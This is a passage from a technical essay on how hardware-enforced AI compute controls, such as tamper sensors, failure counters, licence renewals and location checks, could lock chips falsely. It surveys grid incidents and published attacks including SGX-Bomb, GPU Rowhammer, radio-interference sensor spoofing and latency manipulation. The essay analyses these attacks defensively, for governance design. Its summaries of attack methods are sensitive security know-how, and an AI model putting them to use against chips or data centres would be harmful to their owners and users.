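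Data centres may also be running warmer than they used to, which would leave less time between a cooling fault and an alarm. *Reduced Cooling Redundancy* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a trend towards raising the highest set temperature from 24 °C to 29 °C or more, because each extra degree saves about 2–5% of cooling power.

### Power swings from synchronised training

Training a large model causes regular swings in power even when nothing is wrong. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain these swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, using production data from Microsoft. In each round of training, every GPU processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others. A GPU can draw close to its rated power while it calculates and close to its idle power during the exchange. Because all the GPUs switch between these phases together, their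 swings add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs.

In a large job running on H100 GPUs, an earlier Nvidia accelerator, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Even at 0.2 cycles per second, a chip that trained continuously for five years would go through more than 30 million swings. A voltage-glitch detector would have to ignore all of them and still detect one short attack.

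The peaks can also exceed a data-centre GPU's rated power for about 50 milliseconds, as long as the average over a second stays within the rating, according to Choukse and colleagues. On the GB200, operators can't set the ceiling for these peaks below 110% of the rating. A chip rated at 1,200 watts could therefore briefly draw at least 1,320 watts.

These figures are for power, whereas a glitch detector measures voltage near the chip, which neither Choukse and colleagues nor Ardestani and colleagues report. Regulators between the rack's power supply and the chip keep the voltage fairly steady, but a sudden jump in current can still pull it down briefly before they compensate. Manufacturers already have to design chips to calculate correctly through these dips. However, the deepest normal dip may be close to the mildest harmful glitch, which would make the two hard for a tamper detector to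 distinguish.

Smoothing the load would help. The GB200 can limit how fast its power changes and keep it above a set minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues using data from a real training job, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Meta instead runs extra calculations on its GPUs to fill gaps in the training workload. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training-related pulses in a large cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. Both groups wanted to avoid damaging power equipment and disturbing the grid, not to prevent false tamper alarms.

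Nvidia warns that sudden changes in a data centre's load may cause voltage spikes or sags for other grid customers. The supply to a data centre could therefore fluctuate even when the owner's workload is steady, although backup power systems and voltage regulators would keep most of the disturbance away from the chips.

The sensors can also be inaccurate. At Meta, the racks' power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks were drawing, probably because their manufacturers wanted to avoid underestimates that could lead to overloads. After comparing the readings with those from more accurate instruments, Ardestani and colleagues corrected for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings. If a manufacturer set tamper limits using laboratory instruments and then installed sensors that read high, a normal peak could trigger an alarm.

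Meta's system for preventing overloads also uses averages. It measures power every second but lowers the GPUs' power limits only if the seven-second average approaches the capacity of the equipment that supplies them. This works because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. One of Meta's power panels can run 10% over capacity for 17 minutes, or 40% over for about a minute, before its breaker trips. A temperature sensor might safely use a similar average, since a large device heats up slowly, but averaging over seven seconds would hide the attacks a glitch detector is meant to catch.

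### How a counter took data centres off the grid

A system can tolerate brief disturbances by counting them and responding only when several occur close together, but a grid disturbance can still trigger an unwanted response. In Virginia in July 2024, one caused data-centre power systems with such counters to switch their load to backup power. The same kind of counter in a governed accelerator could lock the chip.

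The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the power grid, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review* (2025). At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cleared it, and the initial dip in voltage lasted only 42 milliseconds.

Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities often try to reconnect a line automatically. This line was set for three attempts at each end. The fault was permanent, so every attempt brought back the short circuit and pulled down the voltage across the area. The first attempt happened at both ends together and the others separately, giving six dips in 82 seconds. The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

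| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | 2 |

Altogether, the six dips lasted about a third of a second.

Uninterruptible power supplies protect data centres from such dips by switching to stored energy as soon as the grid voltage falls. Battery systems normally return to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Some systems use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to reconnect these by hand.

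Some sites also had a counter that, according to NERC, typically moved the data centre to backup power after three voltage disturbances within one minute and kept it there until someone manually reconnected it. In a later presentation, NERC (2025) called this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand lost in the whole event left the grid at that moment. That demand did not return for hours.

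The sudden loss of demand raised the grid's frequency from the normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and its voltage to 7% above normal. Operators had to disconnect some equipment to bring the voltage down, but neither rise was large enough to threaten the grid.

The utility's equipment had cleared every fault properly, and the data centres' equipment had followed its settings, but those settings did not allow for a line that would try to reconnect several times. No ten-second period contained more than two dips, and no minute contained more than four, so the counter would never have tripped with a ten-second window or a limit of five dips per minute.

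Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that cautious settings made sense for each site, because switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing while losing power to a rack of servers is very expensive. As the industry grew, companies copied the same designs from one campus to another, so many sites responded to the same voltage dips together. Savalia recommends coordinating the settings with how utilities reconnect their lines and removing counters that keep a campus off the grid for hours.

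A false alarm that moves a data centre to backup power does not interrupt its computing, but a false lockdown of a governed accelerator does. Copying cautious settings from data-centre power systems would therefore be a mistake, even if those settings had worked perfectly in 2024. Identical limits across a fleet would also make one disturbance more likely to lock many chips at once.

Meta's power controls lift their restrictions automatically. When Ardestani and colleagues created an artificial power shortage, the system lowered the power limits on GPUs running lower-priority jobs. The demanding workload lasted one minute, and the GPUs returned to normal power six minutes after it ended. A counter in a governed accelerator could similarly slow the chip or block new work for a few minutes after repeated voltage events. The owner would lose little from a false alarm, but an attacker could try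 again once the restriction ended.

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in its history.

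In 2026 some data centres responded to protect themselves and caused the abnormal voltage that triggered protection at the others. Something similar might happen among governed accelerators on a shared supply, since a chip that locks while training immediately stops drawing most of its power. Meta's 83,000 GPUs would together draw about 85 megawatts at their usual limit of 1,020 watts each. If many of them locked at the same time, the voltage on local equipment could rise and push the remaining chips towards their limits. Voltage regulators might prevent this, but manufacturers would need to test groups of accelerators as well as single chips.

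### Real heat and false readings

The data centre disconnections in 2024 and 2026 were not deliberate. An attacker trying to force a lockdown could change a chip's actual temperature or voltage, or make a sensor report the wrong value. These attacks require different defences, such as better cooling against real heat and shielding against interference with sensors.

Gao and colleagues studied attackers who rent servers in a shared data centre and generate real heat by running demanding but legitimate programs. This requires only an ordinary tenant's access. When the researchers ran such programs on a 16-core CPU server in a room at about 21 °C, the air leaving the server rose from about 30 °C at idle to 39 °C under the heaviest load.

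An operator who monitors only processor use might miss the attack. Two of the test programs kept every core fully busy, but one drew almost 70 watts more and made the outgoing air almost 7 °C warmer.

Gao and colleagues used simulation to study the effects on an entire data centre. Attacks on fewer than 2% of the servers seriously worsened thermal conditions across the simulated facility, and in severe cases they caused the cooling to fail. The main mechanism was hot air from some servers entering the intakes of others.

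The study did not test accelerators, and its results may not apply well to them. A liquid-cooled rack that sends its heat out of the building warms its neighbours much less than an air-cooled server does. Meta's racks use liquid cooling but release the heat into the room, so they may be more vulnerable. The attacker also has to be a tenant, so the attack is a greater concern for a cloud provider that rents out GPUs than for a developer that uses a whole cluster itself.

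Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues showed in *Trick or Heat?* (2019) that radio interference can change a temperature reading without heating the sensor. The interference produced a steady error in the amplifier that boosts the sensor's weak signal. The researchers did not touch the equipment or alter its software, but they assumed an attacker could see its temperature display or indicator lights.

Their main target was an infant incubator. Transmitting at 4 watts, they made it heat its cabin to 38.5 °C from 1.9 metres away and cool it to 29 °C from 1 metre away, without setting off its automatic temperature alarms. They also manipulated laboratory heating equipment and 3D printers, and they warn that the signals can pass through many walls and windows.

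Forcing a lockdown might take less control over the sensor reading than Tu and colleagues needed, because they had to keep the incubator's reading at a suitable false value without triggering an alarm. Someone trying to lock a governed accelerator would want to trigger the alarm, so pushing the reading past the limit for a moment could be enough.

Reaching a sensor in an accelerator would probably be harder, however, because the reported distances are for open air and an accelerator usually sits inside a metal server in a metal rack. A temperature sensor built into the chip also lacks the external wiring that can pick up interference. Sensors mounted elsewhere on the board or in the wall of an enclosure are more like the ones Tu and colleagues tested, particularly if wires connect them to a separate amplifier. They also found that interference could affect other types of sensor with similar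 amplifiers, and some voltage monitors might have such amplifiers. They did not test an accelerator.

A false sensor reading can also cause real heating. In the incubator experiment, the incubator warmed its cabin because its sensor read lower than the true temperature. A similar error in a data centre's cooling controls could overheat the accelerators, whose own sensors would then correctly detect the heat and trigger lockdown.

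As a defence, Tu and colleagues propose a low-cost circuit that detects interference, so that software can estimate how reliable the sensor is. A governed accelerator could use such a circuit to ignore suspect readings, which would prevent some forced lockdowns. But an owner who wanted to tamper with the chip could create interference on purpose so that it ignored a real warning. To prevent this, the chip would need a second sensor of a different kind to use while the first was unreliable.

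## Integrity checks and failure counters

A chip can also lock because of data, such as an unexpected change in a block of memory or a series of wrong passwords. A tenant or remote user may be able to trigger this kind of lockdown without touching the hardware, just by running a program or sending messages.

### How a memory check works

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, where someone with access to the circuit board could read or change it. Some processors therefore encrypt part of the memory and check it for changes. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature for running sensitive programs in protected areas called enclaves, did both.

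When an SGX processor writes a block of data to protected memory, it uses a secret key to calculate a short authentication tag for the block. When it reads the block back, it recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who changes the data can't produce a matching tag without the key. To stop an attacker from restoring an old block along with its old tag, SGX arranges the tags in a tree, where each level authenticates the one below, and keeps the root inside the processor.

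If the tags don't match, the data has changed since the processor last wrote it. A single wrong bit is enough to fail the check. Like a temperature sensor, the check can't identify the cause of the change, which could be an attacker with a probe, a worn memory cell or a stray particle of radiation.

Intel's design treated every mismatch as a physical attack and responded by locking the processor's memory controller, which stopped the whole machine. The processor already blocked outside software from reading or writing enclave memory, so Intel assumed that only someone tampering with the hardware could corrupt it.

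### SGX-Bomb

Jang, Lee and colleagues showed in *SGX-Bomb* (2017) that this assumption was wrong. They used Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing some rows of a memory chip disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits. Their program ran inside an enclave with an ordinary user's privileges and corrupted its own protected memory. When the program read the damaged data, the check failed and the processor stopped.

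The test machine had an Intel Core i7-6700K processor and 8 gigabytes of Crucial DDR4 memory, with default settings. The fastest lockdown took 283 seconds. Times varied with the physical condition of the memory, and the researchers reported only the fastest time.

They also simulated weaker memory by refreshing it less often. Memory cells leak charge, so the machine normally refreshes each one every 64 milliseconds. With a refresh interval of 128 milliseconds, the fastest lockdown took 30 seconds, and at 503 milliseconds it took one second. Small differences in memory quality could therefore make some machines in a fleet much easier to lock than others.

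The locked machine did not respond to the keyboard or the network. The reset button normally restarted it immediately, but when locked, the machine waited about five seconds, powered off completely and then started again. Jang and colleagues concluded that the processor needed a full power cycle to recover. The lockdown did no permanent damage, but a power cycle doesn't repair weak memory, so the same program could presumably lock the machine again.

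Cloud providers were the researchers' main concern, because they run programs from customers they know little about. SGX made this harder to manage by hiding an enclave's contents and much of its activity from the operator. Jang and colleagues add in the slides for their talk that locking one processor in a multi-processor server would bring down the whole server, forcing a reboot for every customer on it. Some popular services that hold their data in memory needed more than an hour to return to normal speed after a restart. Amazon promised 99.95% monthly uptime at the time, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

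Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017), in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*, also describe SGX halting a machine until someone power-cycles it. They warn that an attacker who corrupted memory on many machines at once could take down an entire cloud provider.

Jang and colleagues tested the attack on a desktop, however, and servers usually have error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ECC stores extra bits that typically let the memory system correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. They argued that ECC would make the attack harder but not rule it out, because Rowhammer can flip several bits in the same block. They described the lock on Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake processors, the generations with SGX at the time, and their description may not apply to later designs.

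Intel blamed vulnerable memory chips. The researchers agreed about the cause but recommended a milder reaction. The processor could disable SGX and let other programs continue, or stop only the enclave whose memory had failed the check. Both options require new hardware. Identifying the responsible enclave could also produce false positives, so the processor might sometimes stop an innocent customer's program.

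The risk of a false lockdown also depends on how much memory the check covers. SGX protected up to 128 megabytes, and one wrong bit anywhere in it was enough to stop the machine. If a governed accelerator applied the same rule to 128 gigabytes, the memory in which an accidental error could cause a lockdown would be about a thousand times larger. Giving the guarantee processor a smaller protected area, on a memory chip that tenants' programs can't use, would avoid most of this risk. Tenants could not disturb neighbouring rows there, and errors in their own data would not affect the lock.

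### Memory errors on GPUs

Researchers have since found that Rowhammer also works on some GPUs. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits across four banks (sections) of memory in an Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU with ECC turned off. Changing a single bit in an image-recognition model reduced its accuracy by 56% to 80%, but the GPU did not lock.

In 2026, several groups used the effect to take control of the computer hosting the GPU. *GPUBreach* (2026) did so despite a common protection that restricts a GPU's access to the host's memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes GeForge, an attack on the RTX 3060 that gave full administrative control of the host. A lockdown would not have helped these attackers, because they needed the machine to keep running.

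Nvidia recommended ECC as the main defence. This worked while bit flips were rare, because two almost never landed in the same block. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 without ECC, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. At that density, some 16-byte blocks contained two wrong bits, which the GPU's ECC can detect but not correct.

With ECC turned on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues estimated that a sustained attack would cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day, based on a published average repair time of 0.3 hours for a cloud GPU server. They estimated that the more vulnerable A5000 would fail every 20 minutes. The attacker must be able to run programs on the GPU but doesn't need administrative privileges.

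This is the closest any of these GPU studies came to a lockdown. The GPU's normal error handling stopped it, and a reset brought it back. ECC made the GPU easier to stop, because without ECC the same two flips would have corrupted the data while the programs kept running.

Even so, the GPU stopped too slowly to be secure. Programs could keep running for about 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error, and the researchers used that time to take control of a host that lacked the memory-access protection. ECC treated a combination of three flips as a correctable error, so the GPU didn't stop at all. The same check could therefore interrupt legitimate work and still fail to stop an attack.

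The result may not apply to the accelerators that governance proposals mainly concern, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in layers close to the processor. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the one GPU with HBM they tested, the A30, or on several newer workstation and server GPUs with other memory. They caution that these GPUs may have different defences that a more sophisticated attack could overcome. TechRadar, reporting on the earlier 2026 attacks, said there were no known cases of anyone using Rowhammer outside research.

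Nvidia's server GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so other programs keep running and the GPU usually doesn't need a full reset. Jang and colleagues proposed something similar for SGX.

Counters that accumulate errors over time create a further risk. After each uncorrectable error, the A6000 replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and the ninth error in a bank sets a flag that makes the GPU eligible for a warranty replacement. In the ECC test, the attack set this flag in less than 18 hours. Lin and colleagues worry that dishonest owners could use the attack to get free replacements. The flag doesn't stop the GPU, but if a governed accelerator locked permanently at the same threshold, a tenant could trigger the lock in less than a day.

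### Counting failed attempts

A failure counter makes a device lock or wait after too many failed attempts. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in many computers, uses one to protect keys that require an authorisation value, such as a PIN. A TPM may be a separate chip or a protected mode of the main processor.

The counter exists because people choose short PINs. Suppose a TPM locks after 32 failures and then subtracts one from its count every two hours. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take more than two years, but without a limit a program might try them all in minutes.

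According to Microsoft's *How the TPM mitigates dictionary attacks*, keeping a separate count for each key is not technically practical, so a TPM has a single lockout for all of them. Failed attempts on one key can therefore block access to the others. If a shared governed accelerator worked this way, one tenant could lock out everyone else by repeatedly entering a wrong value.

The penalty can also increase sharply. A Dell table shows no delay for the seventh failed attempt, one second for the eighth, over four minutes for the twelfth and nearly 24 hours for the thirteenth. The delays before the thirteenth total less than six minutes, so someone able to submit wrong values could block the TPM for nearly a day with little effort.

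Staff can clear a TPM lockout with the right credential. Arch Linux's *tpm2_dictionarylockout(1)* describes a setting for how long users must wait after a failed attempt to use that credential. An attacker could also delay recovery by deliberately entering the wrong credential. On a governed accelerator, a regulator or the manufacturer might hold the credential, so the owner would have to wait for them as well.

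### When losing power counts as a failure

A TPM can also count a failure when nobody has entered a wrong value. An attacker might guess a PIN and cut the power before the TPM saves the failed attempt to permanent memory. To prevent this, a TPM adds one to its failure count if it starts up without having received a proper shutdown command, unless the count is already at its maximum. Zimmerman (2017), in *Run TPM2_Shutdown on system shutdown*, quotes this rule from the TPM 2.0 specification.

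Zimmerman, a Google engineer, was fixing a bug in Linux, which did not send the command to these TPMs when the computer shut down. An ordinary restart could therefore count as a failed attempt. Zimmerman explains in the patch that the TPM would lock the user out once the count was high enough. The maintainers added the fix to existing versions of Linux in July 2017.

The TPM was working as designed, but its rule depended on software written by other developers. A governed accelerator would similarly depend on its drivers, the host's operating system and the data centre's management tools, and an update to any of these could stop it from sending a message the chip requires.

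The fix does not help in a real power failure. Zimmerman confirmed to another developer that cutting the power would affect the count. With the limits in the earlier example, a machine stuck restarting every five minutes would lock its TPM in under three hours. One power cut a day would not lock it, because each failure would be cleared from the count before the next. Outages close together are more dangerous, as they were for the voltage counters in Virginia's data centres, and they would raise the count on every chip that lost power.

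A software attack could have the same effect. A processor locked by a failed memory check can't send a shutdown command to a TPM in the same machine, so each power cycle to recover from the SGX attack would probably add one to the TPM's failure count. An attacker with no access to the TPM could eventually lock it by repeatedly crashing the processor.

### Which failures to count

Many messages to a governed accelerator would carry digital signatures, which are much harder to guess than PINs. An attacker trying a billion values a second against a 128-bit key would need, on average, more than a billion trillion years. Locking the chip after a few invalid signatures would barely improve its protection against guessing, but it would let anyone who can send the chip a message force a lockdown. The chip could instead discard messages with invalid signatures and keep working.

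Someone using voltage glitches to make a chip accept unauthorised firmware may need many tries, and most would probably end in a failed firmware check. A counter that locks the chip after too many failed checks could stop the attack before a try succeeded. Because this kind of glitch usually requires access to the hardware, the chip could count only failed checks at start-up, not invalid messages from the network. This would make it harder for remote attackers to reach the limit, although someone who gained control of the update system could still send corrupted firmware to the whole fleet. An update interrupted by a power cut might also leave damaged firmware that fails the check at every restart, so the chip would need a way to restore a working copy before it reached the limit.

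## Operating licences and lost connections

The chips described so far lock when a battery runs down, a reading crosses a limit or a check fails. A chip with an operating licence, which Foster's planned bill would require, locks when no licence renewal arrives. A damaged cable, or a fault at the organisation that issues the renewals (the licensor), could therefore lock a chip that has nothing wrong with it.

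### The licence protocol

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops it unless the block has recently received permission. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

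Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To request a licence, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends it to the licensor, probably through the owner's systems. If the licensor approves, it signs a licence for that number with a private key. The block checks the signature with a public key the manufacturer wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Every operation then subtracts one, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

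The block generates a new random number for each request, so the owner cannot use a licence twice. The design needs no clock, because the allowance is measured in work rather than time. A licence that lasts 24 hours at full load would last 48 hours at half load, so in a long outage the busiest chips would lock first. A licence with a set expiry date would run out at the same time on busy and idle chips, but each chip would need a trusted clock.

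Thousands of blocks make the chip harder to unlock but also give it more ways to fail. Petrie points out that if any part of an accelerator is broken, the overall computation will be faulty. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-ten-million chance of failing in a given year, about one chip in a thousand would fail every year. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects chip designers to manage the risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

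Petrie also suggests adding glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense an attack. This is much milder than permanently disabling the chip. If an ordinary voltage dip set off a detector, the chip would need a new licence, which it could get in moments if it was connected. But during an outage, the same false alarm would lock the chip until the connection returned.

### Silence and refusal

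Petrie calls the design a "deadman's switch", after the controls that stop a machine when its operator lets go. The chip runs only if it receives permission. If chips instead ran by default and were sent an "off" signal when they broke the rules, a thief or an uncooperative owner could block the signal.

As a result, the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a communication failure. The licensor may have found a violation, its servers may be down, a cable may be cut, or the owner's software may have failed to pass on the request. In each case, no valid licence arrives, the allowance runs down to zero and the chip stops.

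A chip must not run longer when it receives no reply from the licensor than when it receives a refusal. Otherwise, an owner who received a refusal could discard it and claim that the connection had failed. An honest owner with a broken connection therefore gets no more time than one who has broken the rules. The licensor could send signed refusals so that an honest owner would at least know what had happened.

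A locked chip can run again as soon as it receives a licence, so the lockdown is mild unless the licensor loses its private keys. The matching public keys are part of the circuit and can't be replaced, and Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the private keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends storing the keys in certified HSMs and keeping encrypted backups in several places. Those HSMs have their own tamper responses, so if a false alarm erased the keys in one of them and no backup was ready, accelerators would start to lock without any fault in their own sensors.

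To guard against theft of the keys, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence. Reliability depends heavily on how many must cooperate. If three parties were each available 99.9% of the time and their failures were independent, requiring all three would prevent licences from being issued for about 26 hours a year. Requiring any two of the three would reduce this to less than two minutes.

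### How often an outage would outlast the allowance

Suppose a site loses contact with its licensor *f* times a year, the outages last *m* hours on average, and each chip has *g* hours of work left when contact is lost. If the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare, the chance that an outage lasts longer than *g* is exp(−*g*/*m*). The expected number of false lockdowns a year is therefore

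*f* × exp(−*g*/*m*)

With two outages a year averaging four hours each, a one-hour margin gives about 1.6 lockdowns a year, and a 24-hour margin gives about 0.005, or one every 200 years. These rates apply to the whole site, because all its chips normally depend on the same connection and would lock at around the same time.

The second figure is probably far too optimistic. With an exponential distribution, an outage that has already lasted a day should end in another four hours on average, the same as one that has just begun. But restarting a router takes minutes, while repairing a damaged cable or settling a dispute with a network provider can take days, so an outage that has already lasted a day probably has one of the slower causes.

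Long margins give much less protection if a small share of outages are long, even when the frequency and average length of outages stay the same. Suppose there are still two outages a year, averaging four hours overall, but 95% of them average two hours and the other 5% average 42 hours.

| Hours left when contact is lost | Lockdowns a year, exponential outages | Lockdowns a year, with 5% long outages |
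|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 72 | 0.00000003 | 0.02 |
| 168 | practically 0 | 0.002 |

The 5% figure is only illustrative. To choose a margin, an operator would need its own records of long outages, and a site that has been open for only a few years may not have had a long outage yet. An outage at the licensor would affect every site at once. A licensor that relied on a single data centre could be offline for weeks if that data centre failed as badly as the London hospitals' did in 2022.

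The margin also depends on when the last renewal arrived. Suppose each renewal restores a full 24 hours of work. A chip that renews every hour always has at least 23 hours left when contact is lost, and with the original exponential outages it would lock about 0.006 times a year. If it renewed twice a day, it would have between 12 and 24 hours left and would lock about 0.03 times a year. If it renewed once a day, just before its allowance ran out, it would lock about 0.33 times a year, or once every three years. Renewing early is therefore an easy way to prevent false lockdowns, and it doesn't increase the longest time a chip can run without permission.

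A training job that needs all its chips is limited by the chip with the smallest margin. If thousands of chips renewed twice a day at different times, a few would always be near the 12-hour minimum, and the whole job would stop when they locked. This would happen about 0.1 times a year, three times as often as a typical chip would lock. The same applies within a chip whose blocks renew separately.

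This arithmetic doesn't cover a deliberate block. The factor exp(−*g*/*m*) is the chance that an accidental outage lasts long enough to lock the chips, but an attacker can keep the connection closed until the chips lock. A longer margin forces the attacker to maintain the block for longer and gives the owner time to find another route, but it doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed if the owner does nothing.

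To cope with network disruptions, Petrie proposes making licences last for days and planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. The signed licence is safe to carry by any route because nobody can alter it without the private key. But it works only for the number the block generated. If the chip lost power while the licence was on its way, the block would probably have a new number when it restarted, and the courier would have to bring a new licence.

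### Power cuts and restarts

A margin of several days protects only a chip that stays on, because the allowance returns to zero at every start. A storm, a fire or a failed substation can cut a site's power and its network connection at once. If the power came back first, every chip at the site would start with no allowance and no way to get one until the connection returned. If power cuts and network outages were independent, only about one restart in 1,100 would happen while the licensor was out of reach, given the eight hours of lost connection a year in the example above.

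Even with a working connection, a large site could overwhelm the licensor. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or about 23,000 licences a second. If 100,000 of the chips lost power and restarted together, they would need 100 million licences. A licensor that could issue only 23,000 a second would take about 72 minutes to supply them, even if it served no other chips. Spare capacity or a single signature covering many blocks would shorten the wait.

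Frequent restarts would cause more lasting trouble for some of the alternative blocks that Petrie describes. One type uses no random numbers and instead counts licences by permanently altering a tiny fuse-like element for each one. Petrie calculates that 2,000 of these elements would be enough for daily licences over five years. The daily licences would use 1,825, leaving 175 for extra restarts, or 35 a year. A chip that restarted more often would run out of elements early, after which the block could presumably never accept another licence.

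Saving the allowance through a power cut would avoid these problems, but it would also help thieves, who at present lose the remaining allowance when they unplug a chip to steal it. A long grace period therefore weakens protection against theft only slightly. It weakens protection much more against an owner who openly breaks the rules and keeps the chips running, because that owner gets the full period.

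### Updates every ten minutes

Some designers want a much faster response. Davidad, in *flexHEG*, a talk about the requirements for such hardware, suggests that authorities should be able to update a chip's rules "every 10 minutes maybe", so that they could respond to an AI emergency. (Davidad is the name used by David Dalrymple, who has also written about flexHEG with Petrie and Aarne.)

If a chip stopped whenever an update was ten minutes late, almost every outage in the earlier example would lock it, which would happen about 1.9 times a year. Davidad does not specify what a chip should do when an update fails to arrive. The chip could check for new rules every ten minutes but keep running under the old ones for several days if no update arrived.

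However, an owner who wanted to ignore an emergency restriction could block the updates and carry on for those several days. Frequent updates make the response faster for owners who cooperate or who don't know that a restriction is coming. If an owner is willing to cut the connection, the emergency stop takes as long as the grace period, however often the authorities send new rules. Stopping every owner within ten minutes would require chips that stop working whenever they lose their connection for longer than that.

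Davidad wants the chips to work in data centres where data can enter but not leave, and the rules could reach them by one-way broadcast, which would make outages less likely. A site could receive the same broadcast by satellite and by cable, and would lose contact only if both failed. Petrie's licences need a two-way connection, because each chip must first send out its random numbers, around 10 kilobytes of data. Petrie recognises that this may worry operators who keep their data centres off the internet to prevent leaks. The drawback of a broadcast is that it can't answer a random number from a particular chip, so the chip needs something else, such as a reliable clock, to recognise an old message that someone has recorded and replayed.

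Davidad also argues that owners should be able to trust the hardware not to limit their computing except under publicly disclosed policies. This is hard to guarantee when a licence requires renewal, because the licensor can stop a chip by ignoring a renewal request and blame a technical fault. To rule this out, the licensor would have to prove that it had answered every valid request, perhaps by publishing a log.

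### Checking location by signal delay

A regulator may also want to know that a chip is in a permitted country before renewing its licence. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this because its signals often can't reach a chip inside a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a landmark, which is a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device can't answer for it.

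Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes *T* milliseconds to travel one way, the chip can be no more than

*D* = 200 × *T*

kilometres from the landmark. The result is a circle on the map, and the chip passes if no restricted country lies inside it.

IAPS illustrates this with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of the landmark and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the chip within 4,848 kilometres. That area includes much of China, so the regulator can't rule out smuggling and would need to investigate.

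The method is hard to cheat because a signal can't travel faster than light. An attacker can only add delay, which makes the possible area larger and looks suspicious (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). IAPS is more cautious because a private link can be faster than ordinary internet traffic, which rarely takes the shortest route and often waits in queues. Such a link can shorten the delay and make a chip seem closer than it is. A regulator could remove this advantage by calculating distances with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but the radius of each circle would then be 50% larger.

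Under the stricter rule, the Tokyo chip's circle would grow to about 1,400 kilometres and reach China, so the chip would fail despite being honest. After some experiments with real measurements, IAPS estimates that the rule might wrongly fail honest chips in more than half of cases. Better-placed landmarks might reduce the rate.

Someone who wanted an honest chip to fail would only have to delay its replies, which Dorsey describes as suspicious. They would need some control over the chip's connection, but wouldn't have to break any encryption or touch the chip. In the Tokyo example, an extra half a millisecond each way would expand the circle to a radius of 1,033 kilometres, enough to include the nearest corner of China, in Jilin province. Near a border, a shorter delay would be enough. IAPS gives the example of Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.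 To rule out Kaliningrad, a chip beside a landmark in Gdańsk would have to reply with a one-way delay of no more than about half a millisecond, which leaves little room for congestion.

Poor routing can have the same effect without any interference. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Half the Shanghai time, 178 milliseconds, gives a circle with a radius of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the measurement cannot rule out any location.

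Repeating the test helps if the delay comes from temporary congestion, because a chip needs only one fast reply to pass. If half of all attempts failed at random, a test of ten attempts would fail about once in a thousand times. Repetition doesn't help if the cable takes a long route or someone is delaying every signal. A second landmark in a different direction could help with a long route, but someone who controls the chip's only connection can delay its replies to every landmark.

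### When a chip does not reply

Someone could also block the replies entirely. IAPS lists this as one way a smuggler could attack the system, and it treats chips that never report, or stop reporting, as suspicious. It also notes that a chip's usual delay could change because someone has moved the chip or because the data centre has changed its network, so a regulator should investigate.

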